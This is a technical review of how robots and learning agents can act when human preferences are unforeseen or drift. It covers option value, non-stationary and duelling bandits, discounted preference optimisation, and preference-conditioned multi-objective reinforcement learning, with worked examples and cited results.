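A planner that expects preferences it can't list can still choose actions that are easy to undo, or wait until it knows more. Suppose the robot's maker offers to use footage from the robot's camera to improve its navigation. Better navigation is worth 1 a month to the owner, or 10 in total with a monthly discount factor of 0.9. There is a 5% chance that within a month she will find an objection that nobody has thought of, and no chance of one after that.

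If she shares the footage for good and then finds an objection, she ends up with a loss of L. If she waits a month, she can refuse without loss, but if she has no objection, the benefits start later and are worth only 9. If she shares now with a right to withdraw and then finds an objection, she ends up with a loss of 5, because someone may already have seen the footage. The expected values are 9.5 − 0.05L for sharing for good, 8.55 for waiting, and 9.25 for sharing with a right to withdraw, before any charge for that right.

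| Loss L | Share for good | Wait a month | Share with a right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.00 | 8.55 | 9.25 |
| 19 | 8.55 | 8.55 | 9.25 |
| 60 | 6.50 | 8.55 | 9.25 |

Without a right to withdraw, waiting is better than sharing if L is above 19. The right to withdraw is worth up to 0.25 if L is 10. If L is 60, sharing with that right is worth 2.75 more than sharing for good but only 0.70 more than waiting, so the right is worth up to 0.70 to the owner. The values of waiting and of sharing with a right to withdraw don't depend on L, which makes both attractive to a planner that has little idea how bad an objection could be.

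Delay is useful only if the risk falls or the planner learns something in the meantime. If new objections remained just as likely every month, the owner would face the same choice next month, so she should share at once if the expected value is positive and never if it is negative. A right to withdraw would still help, because she could use it whenever an objection came up.

The method needs fewer numbers than a full list of preferences, but it still needs some. The owner only has to know whether L is above or below 19, not its exact value. If she has no idea, she can't use the calculation to decide whether to wait or to share for good. Preparing for the worst case can work when the possible preferences are known, but it doesn't help here because she can always imagine an L large enough to rule out sharing.

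Waiting has risks too, because an unforeseen concern can make inaction harmful. For example, with better navigation, the robot might have found a leak under the sink before the water ruined the floor. The best guide to the numbers is probably a record of how often owners raised a concern that wasn't on the maker's list, how soon they raised it, and how much harm the robot had done by then.

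## Following a drifting preference without forecasting it

A new product has no such record, and even a familiar robot may have no usable estimate of how often its owner changes her mind. The robot can then respond to each change when it happens instead of forecasting it. How much it loses depends on how hard its actions are to undo and how quickly it can detect a change.

### Replanning as if today's wish were permanent

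The simplest method is to replan. Each morning the robot takes the owner's current wish, works out the best plan assuming she will never change it, and follows that plan for the day. This method needs no probabilities for how θ changes.

With γ = 0.9, a robot that expects every wish to be permanent changes mode whenever the penalty is below 10. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the wish persists from one day to the next with probability 0.7. The robot's value A on a morning when its mode already matches the wish satisfies

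A = 1 + 0.9 · [ 0.7A + 0.3(A − 3) ]

which gives A = 1.9. A robot that never changes mode has a value of 5.8 from the same start. The replanning robot is in the right mode every day, but on three mornings in ten it loses 3 by changing, which leaves an average of 0.1 a day. The robot that never changes is right only half the time and averages 0.5. Recomputing the plan every morning doesn't correct the mistake, because every plan allows for one change of mode at most and leaves out the ones that will follow.

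Replanning is still optimal if the penalty is below the switching threshold, which is 1.56 for p = 0.7 and 3.57 for p = 0.9. If changing mode has no penalty, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow, and a forecast is useless. So replanning works well when actions are easy to reverse, as when choosing music for someone, or when preferences outlast the consequences of acting on them. It works poorly for planning someone's kitchen, which is hard to change and may outlast the preferences it was designed for.

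A more cautious robot could keep its mode until it has been wrong three mornings in a row, then change on the fourth. After three wrong mornings, it has lost as much as the penalty for changing. The table gives the value of each rule when the penalty is 3 and the robot starts on a morning when its mode matches the preference.

| Rule | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replan every morning | 1.9 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
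| Never change mode | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Change after three wrong mornings | 5.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |

The waiting robot is never the best of the three, but it comes within 0.6 of the best in every column without knowing p.

### Learning from one reward at a time

These robots hear the owner's wish every morning, but many agents only find out how well their last action was received. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses one of K options ("arms") at each step and sees only that arm's reward. There are no states, so a choice doesn't affect which arms or rewards come later. A robot that picks one of two modes each day and gets a rating in the evening faces a two-armed bandit problem, if switching modes has no penalty.

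Researchers measure performance by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with some rival. The traditional rival always plays the single arm that turns out best overall. If the owner wants speed for 50 days and quiet for the next 50, a robot that stays in fast mode has no regret by this measure, although it was wrong half the time. Dynamic regret uses a stronger rival that plays the best arm at every step:

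dynamic regret = Σₜ [ μₜ* − μₜ(aₜ) ]

Here μₜ(a) is the expected reward of arm a at step t, μₜ* is the highest expected reward of any arm at that step, and aₜ is the arm the agent chose. The same robot has a dynamic regret of 50.

No agent can keep dynamic regret low if rewards may jump around without limit. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore assume a variation budget V, a cap on the total change over T steps:

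Σₜ maxₐ | μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a) | ≤ V

The budget doesn't restrict when changes happen or what shape they take. A hundred shifts of 0.01 use as much of it as one jump from 0 to 1. This makes it convenient for describing preferences that nobody can forecast, since it doesn't require a list of possible preferences or the probabilities of moving between them.

### How much of the past to keep

An agent in a changing world has to estimate each arm's current reward from old observations. As with BECON, using a longer record makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date.

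Suppose the agent averages the last w observations of an arm, each with random noise of standard deviation σ, while the true reward moves steadily by δ per step. The average observation is about w/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind by δw/2. The noise in the average is σ/√w. The total error is then roughly

error ≈ δw/2 + σ/√w

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ/2 = σ/(2w^(3/2)), so the best window is

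w = (σ/δ)^(2/3)

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the best window is 100 observations, and the error is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A window of 25 gives an error of 0.21, and a window of 400 gives 0.25. The exponent of 2/3 also appears in Bui and Huynh's rule for how far back an agent should look.

The agent has to guess δ, but a bad guess increases the error by a limited amount. If the true drift is ten times faster than assumed, the window of 100 gives an error of 0.60, while the best window of about 22 would give 0.32. If the drift is ten times slower, the window of 100 gives an error of 0.105, while the best window would give 0.070.

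Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two ways of forgetting old data. In the sliding-window method, each arm's score is its average reward over the last w steps plus a bonus, which is larger if the agent has rarely tried the arm in that period. The agent plays the arm with the highest score. If it neglects an arm for long enough, few recent observations of that arm remain, so the bonus grows until the agent tries it again. The other method multiplies the weight of each past observation by a factor such as 0.99 at every step, which gives it a memory of about 100 steps.

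An agent can also restart at fixed intervals, discarding everything it has learned. Each restart wastes data that is still useful, but this method lets the agent use any algorithm designed for a stable environment.

Change-point detection replaces the fixed schedule with a test. The robot could discard its old data whenever the owner complains on at least four days out of five. With the earlier complaint probabilities of 0.2 in the right mode and 0.8 in the wrong one, this rule gives a false alarm in 0.7% of five-day periods and detects a real change within the first five days 74% of the time. Lowering the threshold to three complaints raises the detection rate to 94% and the false alarm rate to 5.8%. Unlike the filter that updates a belief about θ, the test doesn't require the probability that a wish persists. It works best for abrupt changes, because a slow drift may never produce enough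 complaints in a five-day period.

None of these tests can detect a change in something the agent never tries. Suppose the owner is content with fast mode but has come to like quiet mode much better. Her ratings of fast mode stay the same, so the robot has no sign that anything has changed. An agent therefore has to keep trying options that currently look worse, for as long as preferences may change.

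Garivier and Moulines prove that this conflicts with good performance in a stable world. The best algorithms for stable problems try inferior arms so rarely that their regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Any such algorithm has regret at least of order T/log T on some problem with two changes, which is nearly as bad as never adapting. In their simulation with three arms and 10,000 steps, the third arm's chance of a reward rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at step 3,000 and fell back at step 5,000. The standard algorithm found the improved arm quickly because it had tried that arm so little that its score still included a large bonus. After the second change, it took a very long time to return to the best arm because 2,000 steps of success had kept the third arm's average high. The methods that forget adapted to both changes much faster.

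### The price of drift

With the best window, the error at each step is 1.5 · σ^(2/3) · δ^(1/3). If the total drift over T steps is V, then δ = V/T, and the total error is proportional to V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

Besbes and colleagues prove that bandits have essentially this rate. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a budget V between 1/K and T/K. For every possible algorithm, even one that knows V, some sequence of rewards within the budget causes a dynamic regret of at least a constant times

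(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

The proof constructs a worst-case sequence by dividing time into batches of length Δ and making one randomly chosen arm in each batch better than the rest by about 1/√Δ. This advantage is just too small for an agent to identify the arm within the batch, so the agent loses about √Δ per batch, and what it has learned is useless in the next one. Shorter batches would increase the total loss but use up the variation budget faster. The shortest batches the budget allows are about (T/V)^(2/3) long, ignoring the number of arms, and this length gives the bound.

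The algorithm Rexp3 achieves this rate up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of K, without forecasting how rewards will move. It divides the T steps into batches of Δ steps and restarts an older algorithm, Exp3, at the beginning of each batch. Exp3 chooses arms at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the rewards they have earned, and always leaves every arm some chance. Its regret against the best single arm over Δ steps is of order √Δ, even if an adversary picks the rewards. This adds up to about T/√Δ over the T/Δ batches. The best single arm in a batch can be worse than the best choice at each step, but only by as much as rewards vary within that batch, which adds at most 2VΔ in total. Balancing the two terms again gives batches of about (T/V)^(2/3) steps.

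Regret grows more slowly if preferences change only a few times and by a noticeable amount. Garivier and Moulines assume that the agent knows the number of changes N in advance and that every suboptimal arm trails the best one by some minimum margin. Their sliding-window method then has regret of at most order √(NT log T), and no method can do better than order √T. For fixed N, the upper bound grows more slowly than T^(2/3) because the agent doesn't face a long series of changes too small to detect.

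Under these rates, the average regret per step falls towards zero only if drift slows down, as it does when V stays fixed while T grows. If a preference instead keeps changing at the same pace, so that V = vT for some constant v, the bound becomes (Kv)^(1/3) · T. This grows in proportion to time, so more experience no longer reduces the average loss. If the preference changes eight times more slowly, the bound halves, but nothing the agent does can eliminate the loss.

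For example, if the robot owner's wish persists from one day to the next with probability 0.9, she never stops changing it. Even if she told the robot each evening what she had wanted that day, a robot that followed yesterday's wish would be wrong on one day in ten. Years of data would not help, because each change is unpredictable. Dynamic regret must therefore grow linearly even in the simplest model with the preference in the state, where each day has the same chance of a switch.

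Linear regret can still be acceptable. A robot that is wrong one day in ten has linear regret, but it may serve its owner well. Dynamic regret compares the robot with a benchmark that knows of each change before acting, so some of the regret comes only from the robot's inability to foresee changes. In practice, the average regret per day matters more than whether total regret grows linearly.

### When each choice affects the next

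Bandit theory leaves out the loss from changing modes, which is what made replanning fail. A robot that hears the owner's wish every morning and always follows it has no dynamic regret in the bandit sense, but it loses 3 whenever it changes mode. To account for such effects, the theory has to include states.

One line of research lets an adversary choose a new reward function at every step. In *Online Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) assume that the transition probabilities are fixed and known, and that the agent sees the complete reward function after each step. They show that the agent's regret compared with the best fixed policy grows only as √T over T steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. The bound holds even if the rewards follow no pattern. But the comparison is again with a single policy for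 the whole period, which may be a poor standard for someone who wanted different things in different years. The adversary also has to fix the rewards beforehand, so the result doesn't cover preferences that the agent's own actions have changed.

Another line of research compares the agent with a benchmark that adapts, and tries to avoid needing an estimate of the drift in advance. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) presents a method called MASTER, which can turn many algorithms for nearly stable problems into algorithms for drifting ones. It runs copies of the original algorithm over periods of different lengths, compares their rewards, and restarts if the differences suggest that the environment has changed. In most of the settings covered, including bandits and several kinds of MDP, its dynamic regret is of the order of the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)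 · T^(2/3), where L is the number of changes and V is their total size, and it requires neither as an input.

MASTER's regret guarantee may take too many steps to become useful. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can have a regret above T after T steps, so a bound greater than T contains no information. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) reports that MASTER's bound stays above T until T is unreasonably large, and that its test for change does not trigger at practical horizons. MASTER then behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. In the paper's simulated bandit problems, methods with a dedicated change detector did better. A household robot that makes one decision a day makes about 3,650 in ten years, so the constants that theorists usually omit probably matter more to its owner than the order of growth.

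Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, adjust how much an agent explores. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for acting randomly, with a weight λ that is usually fixed or follows a rule made for stable problems. If the best policy moves by ξ at some step, their bound on the regret at that step has the form

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ

for two constants C₁ and C₂. The first term is the loss from adapting too slowly and the second is the loss from acting too randomly. The sum is smallest at λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so if drift becomes four times as fast, the weight on randomness should double. The agent can't observe ξ. Instead, their method, AES, uses the agent's errors in predicting its own future rewards, which tend to rise when something has changed. Specifically, it uses the 90th percentile of recent errors.

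For problems with finitely many states and actions, the main term of the regret bound for AES grows as √(BT), where B is the total change in rewards and transitions. The bound assumes that the drift signal is never smaller than the true drift, and errors from learning action values appear in a separate term. The proof also assumes that the learning rate, which is tied to λ, never falls, so it doesn't cover the calm periods in which AES is supposed to reduce exploration.

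The choice of rival is also a problem. At each step, the rival follows the policy that would be best if the current rewards and transitions lasted forever, as the replanning robot with a value of 1.9 does. An agent with low regret against this rival comes close to replanning perfectly, which is good if changes are rare or easy to follow but bad if following them loses a lot of reward.

Wang and colleagues added AES to four standard algorithms and tested them on 12 simulated control tasks, mostly robots that walk or grasp. They measured how long performance took to return to its earlier level after an abrupt change, as a share of total training. The average fell from 14.0% to 7.7% for one algorithm and from 12.1% to 8.4% for another, and the other two improved by similar amounts. But some of the benefit has little to do with drift. On one group of five tasks, AES raised the score of the algorithm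 SAC by 24% even when nothing changed, while the share of performance lost to abrupt changes fell only from 33% to 30%. For PPO on the same tasks, that share rose from 25% to 27%. Many of the simulated changes also affected the robot's body or surroundings rather than its goal, so they are more like a worn motor than a change in what its owner wants.

### Feedback given as comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two options than to rate one. In a duelling bandit problem, the agent picks two arms at each step and learns only which one the person prefers. A common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring option i to option j depends on the difference between their rewards:

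Pr(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

If the rewards are equal, the answer is a coin toss, and a difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%.

Saha and Gupta (2022), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, let the probability of preferring one arm to another change over time. Regret is now the average shortfall of the two chosen arms compared with the best one. With K arms and T rounds, it grows at most as √(SKT), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the preferences have S switches that matter, and as (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) if their total variation is V. These are the same rates as for ordinary bandits, so learning from comparisons instead of ratings is slower by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

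The window formula also applies to yes-or-no answers, where the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If the probability of preferring quiet to fast mode moves by 0.001 per comparison, the best window is 500^(2/3), or about 63 comparisons. The error is still about 0.09, so the owner would have to answer many questions for a rather rough estimate.

Comparisons also do not reveal changes that affect all options equally. If the owner grows tired of the robot, she may still prefer quiet to fast mode as often as before. The robot can detect that she is tired of it only if "off" is one of the options.

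Developers of language models use comparisons on a large scale, for example in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Ordinary DPO gives a judgement from three years ago the same weight as one from last week. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) multiply each pair's contribution by a discount factor that shrinks as the pair ages, similar to discounting in a bandit. They assume that the Bradley–Terry rewards drift by a limited total amount and that the policy is log-linear. The expected regret then falls with the number of pairs n as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many pairs. In their experiments, they simulated drift by switching between reward models that labelled the data.

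A single discount factor works poorly when some preferences change faster than others. Someone's taste in tone may change within months, but nobody is likely to start preferring wrong answers to arithmetic questions. Discounting all old comparisons at the same rate throws away evidence about the stable preference as well as the changing one.

### Forgetting only what has changed

*PEARL* tries to avoid this waste. Its system chooses one of several language models' responses to show a user, who then rates it. The system predicts ratings from features of the user and the response, and tracks how certain it is about each direction in feature space. In standard methods, this certainty only grows, so a system that has learned that a user wants short, formal answers will stay confident about length even after the user begins to prefer long ones.

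After each rating, the method updates a running average of the prediction error for that user and explores more if this average is high. If the latest error exceeds the running average, the method also reduces its certainty, but only along the features of the response that caused the error. An unexpected rating of a long answer should therefore make the system less certain about the user's preferred length without affecting what it has learned about formality. If only 5 out of 128 dimensions have changed, uniform forgetting has to add about 25 times as much uncertainty in total to achieve the same effect in those five.

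The test used ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After training on half of each user's data, the researchers inverted some users' ratings, so that those users' favourite responses became their lowest rated. The table gives the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data when half of the users changed. Results are averaged over 20 runs.

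| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Best available response every time | 0.875 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Restart when errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Highest predicted rating, no exploration | 0.601 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No learning after the change | 0.541 |

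When no preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the method without exploration scored 0.684, so readiness for change lowered the score by only 0.003. When three quarters of the users changed, the system that had stopped learning fell to 0.480, below random choice.

Three details weaken the case for selective forgetting. The windows covered at most the last 1,000 interactions of all users together, less than one per user, so their poor results aren't surprising. The advantage over no exploration also appeared only after several passes through the same conversations. After the first pass it was 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance, and a deployed system can't replay a conversation to see how the user would have rated another answer. Finally, the test inverted all of a user's ratings, reversing their views on accuracy as well as style, so it didn't include the partial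 change that motivated the method. With a more gradual drift, selective forgetting added only 0.2 points.

The running average responds to a change after a single interaction because it gives 70% of the weight to the latest error, but it responds just as strongly to one careless rating. Certainty fell after about 40% of interactions, and many of these drops were probably false alarms. They may be harmless, since a false alarm only leads to some extra exploration.

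*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) adapts product summaries to individual shoppers. Its system groups review sentences into ten themes, such as scent or packaging, and keeps a weight for each theme that estimates how much the shopper cares about it. It uses these weights to select sentences, which a language model turns into a summary. If the shopper rates the summary above their usual level, the system multiplies the weights of the themes the summary emphasised by a factor greater than 1, and it shrinks those weights if the rating is below that level.

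For bounded feedback, Roy and colleagues prove a regret bound whose main term grows roughly as (1 + V)√T, where V is the total movement of the user's true weights. If V grows as fast as √T, the bound grows in proportion to T. The bound applies to a substitute loss, which measures whether the estimated weights agree with the feedback received, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show how close the estimates are to the true weights. The learning rate in their method falls over time, so the system adapts more slowly the longer it works with a user. A constant learning rate would give about √((1 + V)T), but the designer would have to know V to choose it.

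To test adaptation, they simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one theme to another. The system's estimates of that interest lagged behind the change. A version that always selected the highest-scoring sentences recovered poorly, because it kept showing the old theme and so learned little about the new one. Adding randomness to the selection helped, as bandit theory predicts.

In a separate study, 61 people compared summaries of films and shows for a given viewing scenario and chose the personalised one in 69.9% of 259 comparisons. This is decent evidence that people like summaries that fit their interests, but it is no evidence about tracking drift, because no participant's interests changed during the study.

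This reliance on simulation is typical. Besbes and colleagues let rewards follow sine waves, and all the bandit, control and language-model experiments above use changes that researchers designed. Simulation lets researchers know the true preference at every step, which they need in order to measure dynamic regret. But simulated users usually switch cleanly from one set of preferences to another and keep giving honest ratings, while real users may be undecided for weeks, stop rating, or stop using the product. Methods that perform well on inverted ratings could therefore be tuned to a kind of change that hardly ever happens.

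### When old successes mislead

A language model can also adapt without changing its parameters, by using a record of earlier interactions in its input. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning if the record includes actions and their results and the model uses it to choose better actions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys this kind of learning when the world changes. A longer record provides more evidence in a stable task, but after a change, part of it may be obsolete. That part can become useful again if the old situation returns.

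Suppose the record contains thirty days of fast cleaning with top ratings, followed by three days of fast cleaning with the lowest rating. The owner now wants quiet. A model that weighs all days equally will continue to favour fast mode. Selecting the highest-rated examples makes this worse, because they all come from before the change. Many systems retrieve past cases that resemble the present one or had good results, and the first thirty days appear to meet both criteria. The record has no successful examples of quiet mode, and it can't have any until the model has tried that mode at least once.

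Which evidence goes out of date depends on what has changed. If the robot's wheels wear out, its old records no longer show what each mode does. If the owner's preference changes, the records still correctly show how loud fast mode is and how long it takes, and only the ratings are out of date. A system could therefore keep the descriptions of what happened and remove or relabel the ratings, so that it doesn't have to relearn how its actions work.

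Run and Ding argue that common tests don't show whether a model can follow a drifting preference. Many tests measure performance on new tasks or improvement with longer records, and a model can do well on both while relying on outdated examples. They recommend measuring how fast performance recovers after a change, how much outdated examples reduce performance, and whether the model can reuse old evidence when an earlier situation returns. They also recommend varying how often changes happen and how visible they are.

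The few available results are not encouraging. Roy and colleagues gave one language model, Gemma-3-4B, a record of its recent selections and the user's ratings. Its final score was 0.474, compared with 0.468 without the record and 0.701 for their own system with explicit weights. The comparison involved only three simulated users and a small model, so it is weak evidence about the strongest current models. But it is consistent with the finding in *HorizonBench* that even much stronger models benefited from a sentence stating the change. A household robot could add such a sentence to its record, for example "Since Monday she has preferred quiet", as soon as a change detector or the owner gave it reason to.

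## Policies prepared for many possible preferences

Once the robot has noticed that its owner now prefers quiet, it still needs a good policy for quiet, and learning one from scratch could take weeks. If a designer can list what matters to the owner, the robot can learn in advance how to behave for every balance between speed and quiet. It can then change its behaviour as soon as the balance changes, without having to forecast when or how the owner's preferences will drift.

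### Rewards with several parts

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a vector of rewards at each step, with one number per objective, so each policy has a vector of values. Preference weights turn this vector into a single number. If speed has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, a policy with value V₁ for speed and V₂ for quiet has an overall value of wV₁ + (1 − w)V₂. When preferences drift, w changes but the policy's V₁ and V₂ stay the same.

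Suppose the robot also has a medium mode. A fast day gives 1 point for speed, a quiet day gives 1 point for quiet, and a medium day gives 0.6 points for each. The table shows four policies, with γ = 0.9 and no penalty for changing mode.

| Policy | Values (speed, quiet) | Worth at w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | (10, 0) | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Always quiet | (0, 10) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
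| Always medium | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mostly fast, sometimes quiet | (8, 2) | 2 | 5 | 6.2 | 8 |

The medium policy is worth 6 whatever the weights. The fast policy is worth 10w, so it beats medium only if w is above 0.6, and the quiet policy beats medium only if w is below 0.4. Medium is therefore best for w between 0.4 and 0.6. The mixed policy is worth 2 + 6w. It beats medium only if w is above 2/3 and beats fast only if w is below 1/2, so it is never best. However, no listed policy dominates it, meaning that none does at least as well on both objectives and better on one.

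*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) distinguishes the Pareto frontier from the convex coverage set. The frontier contains every undominated value vector, while the coverage set contains only those that are best for some weighting of the objectives. Of these four policies' value vectors, (8, 2) is on the frontier but not in the coverage set.

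Leaving out the (8, 2) mode does no harm if the robot may alternate between modes, because splitting its time equally between fast and medium gives (8, 3), which is just as fast and quieter. The omission can matter if the robot must keep to one mode and a weighted sum doesn't describe what the owner wants. For example, if she wants as much speed as possible with at least 2 points of quiet, (8, 2) is the best of the four modes, but no weights would make the robot choose it.

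With weighted sums, gradual drift can also change the best policy abruptly. If w rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the best policy switches from medium every day to fast every day. The Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) rule instead minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal result, here (10, 10). At w = 0.75, the largest shortfall is 2.5 for fast, 3 for medium and 2 for the mixed policy, so the rule chooses the mixed policy. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smoothed version of this rule. For MDPs small enough to store in a table, they prove that, under mild conditions, each set of weights has exactly one best value vector, and that a small change in the weights moves it only a little. This seems a better fit for someone whose tastes shift slowly, but most research still uses weighted sums.

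### Recomputing values for new weights

A robot that stores a few policies can quickly work out what each is worth under new weights. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) explain how in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward as φ(s, a, s′) · **w**, where φ lists the relevant features of a step and **w** is the vector of their weights. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of these features that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π:

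ψπ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … | s, a, π ]

The value of the action is then

Qπ(s, a) = ψπ(s, a) · **w**

The weights do not appear in ψ, so when they change, the robot only has to repeat the multiplication. The value pairs in the table above are successor features in this sense.

The robot can also combine its stored policies. For each action, it finds the highest value that any stored policy could achieve after that action, and it takes the action for which this value is highest. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement and prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy.

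The robot can do better than any of its stored policies. Suppose it has stored only the medium policy, and w rises to 0.7. One fast day followed by medium days is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.1, compared with 6 for medium throughout, so the robot chooses fast today. The same calculation leads it to choose fast every day after, and going fast every day is worth 7.

A penalty of 2 for changing mode can prevent this improvement. Even if the owner cares only about speed, switching to fast mode for one day and then back is worth 1 − 2 + 0.9 × (6 − 2) = 2.6, so the robot stays in medium mode, which is worth 6. Switching to fast mode permanently would be worth 8, but the robot can calculate this only if it has also stored the fast policy.

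Barreto and colleagues bound the loss from using old policies under new weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φₘₐₓ · d + ε)

Here d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has an optimal policy, φₘₐₓ is the length of the longest feature vector, and ε is the error in the stored values. With γ = 0.9, moving from w = 0.5 to 0.7 gives a bound of 5.7, although the actual loss in the example without a penalty was zero. The bound guarantees a small loss only when the new weights are very close to weights the agent has trained on.

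In one experiment, an agent using successor features collected objects in four rooms, and the rewards for each class of object changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. Its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another experiment, an agent using the same method learned to move a simulated arm to four targets and also improved on eight targets it had never trained on.

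*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) combines successor features with a way of choosing which weights to train on. In the example, the robot would first train at w = 0 and w = 1 and find the quiet and fast policies. These are equally good at w = 0.5, so it would train there next and find medium. Medium ties with quiet at w = 0.4 and with fast at w = 0.6. Training at those two weights finds nothing better, so the search ends after five training runs with policies that cover every possible weight.

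### One network for all weights

A library of policies works less well if preferences keep changing. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in a simulated mine that digs up and sells two ores while using as little fuel as possible. The weights represent prices, which change while the agent is still learning. The paper compares a network trained only for the current weights, a growing library of networks, and a single network that takes the weights as input.

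The conditioned network trains on each experience twice, once with the current preference weights and once with weights drawn at random from those used earlier. The second update stops it from forgetting how to act under old preferences. A separate memory stores episodes with very different results, because a memory filled with recent episodes contains little that is useful for other weights.

The table shows the average loss per episode late in training with this diverse memory, compared with the best policy for the current weights.

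| Method | Sudden change every 50,000 steps | Steady movement to a new target every 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Network for the current weights only | 0.207 | 0.319 |
| Library of networks | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned network | 0.068 | 0.064 |

The library of networks did as well as the conditioned network when preferences changed rarely, but under constant drift it did worse than an agent with no memory of earlier preferences. The preference weights changed before any network in the library could become accurate, so the agent often chose the wrong network. The conditioned network handled both rare changes and constant drift. When changes were rare, it depended on the diverse memory, without which its loss was 0.184.

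The envelope method of Yang and colleagues makes this training more efficient. Ordinary updates for a set of weights ω use only the values that the network has stored under ω. The envelope update also searches the values stored under other weights:

target = r + γQ(s′, a\*, ω\*), where a\* and ω\* maximise ω · Q(s′, a, ω′) over all a and ω′

Q is a vector with one value per objective. Suppose the agent has found only (8, 2), worth 5, while training at w = 0.5, but has already found (6, 6) at w = 0.45. The envelope update lets it use (6, 6), worth 6, at w = 0.5 immediately instead of having to discover it again, as it would with ordinary updates. Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the envelope update leads to the optimal value for every set of weights, at least when the agent can store values exactly.

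One test used a tree with 64 fruits, each the best choice for some balance of six nutrients. The envelope method scored 0.987, compared with 0.914 for ordinary updates, on a measure of how completely and accurately each method found the fruits. In a version of the video game Super Mario with five objectives, its average utility was about twice as high (321 against 163), although results varied a lot between the five runs.

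### Do these policies follow their weights?

Researchers designed conditioned networks to handle preference weights that shift during use. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), on AI managers that coordinate people and software agents, is therefore too sweeping when it describes multi-objective methods as breaking under such shifts. But results from 2026 show that a network can take weights as input and still not follow them.

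de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, first criticise the usual way of measuring success. The expected utility metric takes each set of weights and counts the best result the agent produced under any weights. A robot that cleaned quietly when asked for speed, and fast when asked for quiet, would get a perfect score. They propose to measure instead whether raising the weight of an objective raises the return on that objective, using a rank correlation between −1 and 1. They trained 30 agents per method in each of three games and evaluated the best runs.

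| Game | Correlation between weight and return |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |
| Team battle game | avoiding death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, avoiding death 0.96 |

In Tetris the weights worked well. When the researchers switched them halfway through a game to reward only rotation, the agent rotated pieces much more often after a short delay, without retraining. In the other two games, some weights had little effect or the opposite of the intended one. Expected utility did not reflect this, and in both games an agent that ignored the weights even scored higher on it than the conditioned agent. This is a serious problem when preferences drift, because an owner who gives quiet more weight could end up with more noise.

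Training can also damage a policy in a way that shows only after a preference has drifted. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes reusing each experience by relabelling it with different preference weights, which should give the agent more to learn from. One form of this method relabels experience as if the agent had aimed for the balance it achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) tested this form in 36 combinations of algorithm and simulated control task. It made results worse in 19 and better in one.

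They attribute the harm to a loss of coverage. Suppose a hopping robot falls over after a few steps when asked to balance speed against energy use. Relabelling records the balance it achieved in those few steps as the one requested, and after many such episodes the network has learned little about other balances. In the harmed cases, the agent got less than 90% of its normal utility on 69% of the possible preference weights. In most of the harmed cases they examined closely, the agent still did well near the balance it had achieved, so testing only at those weights could miss the problem.

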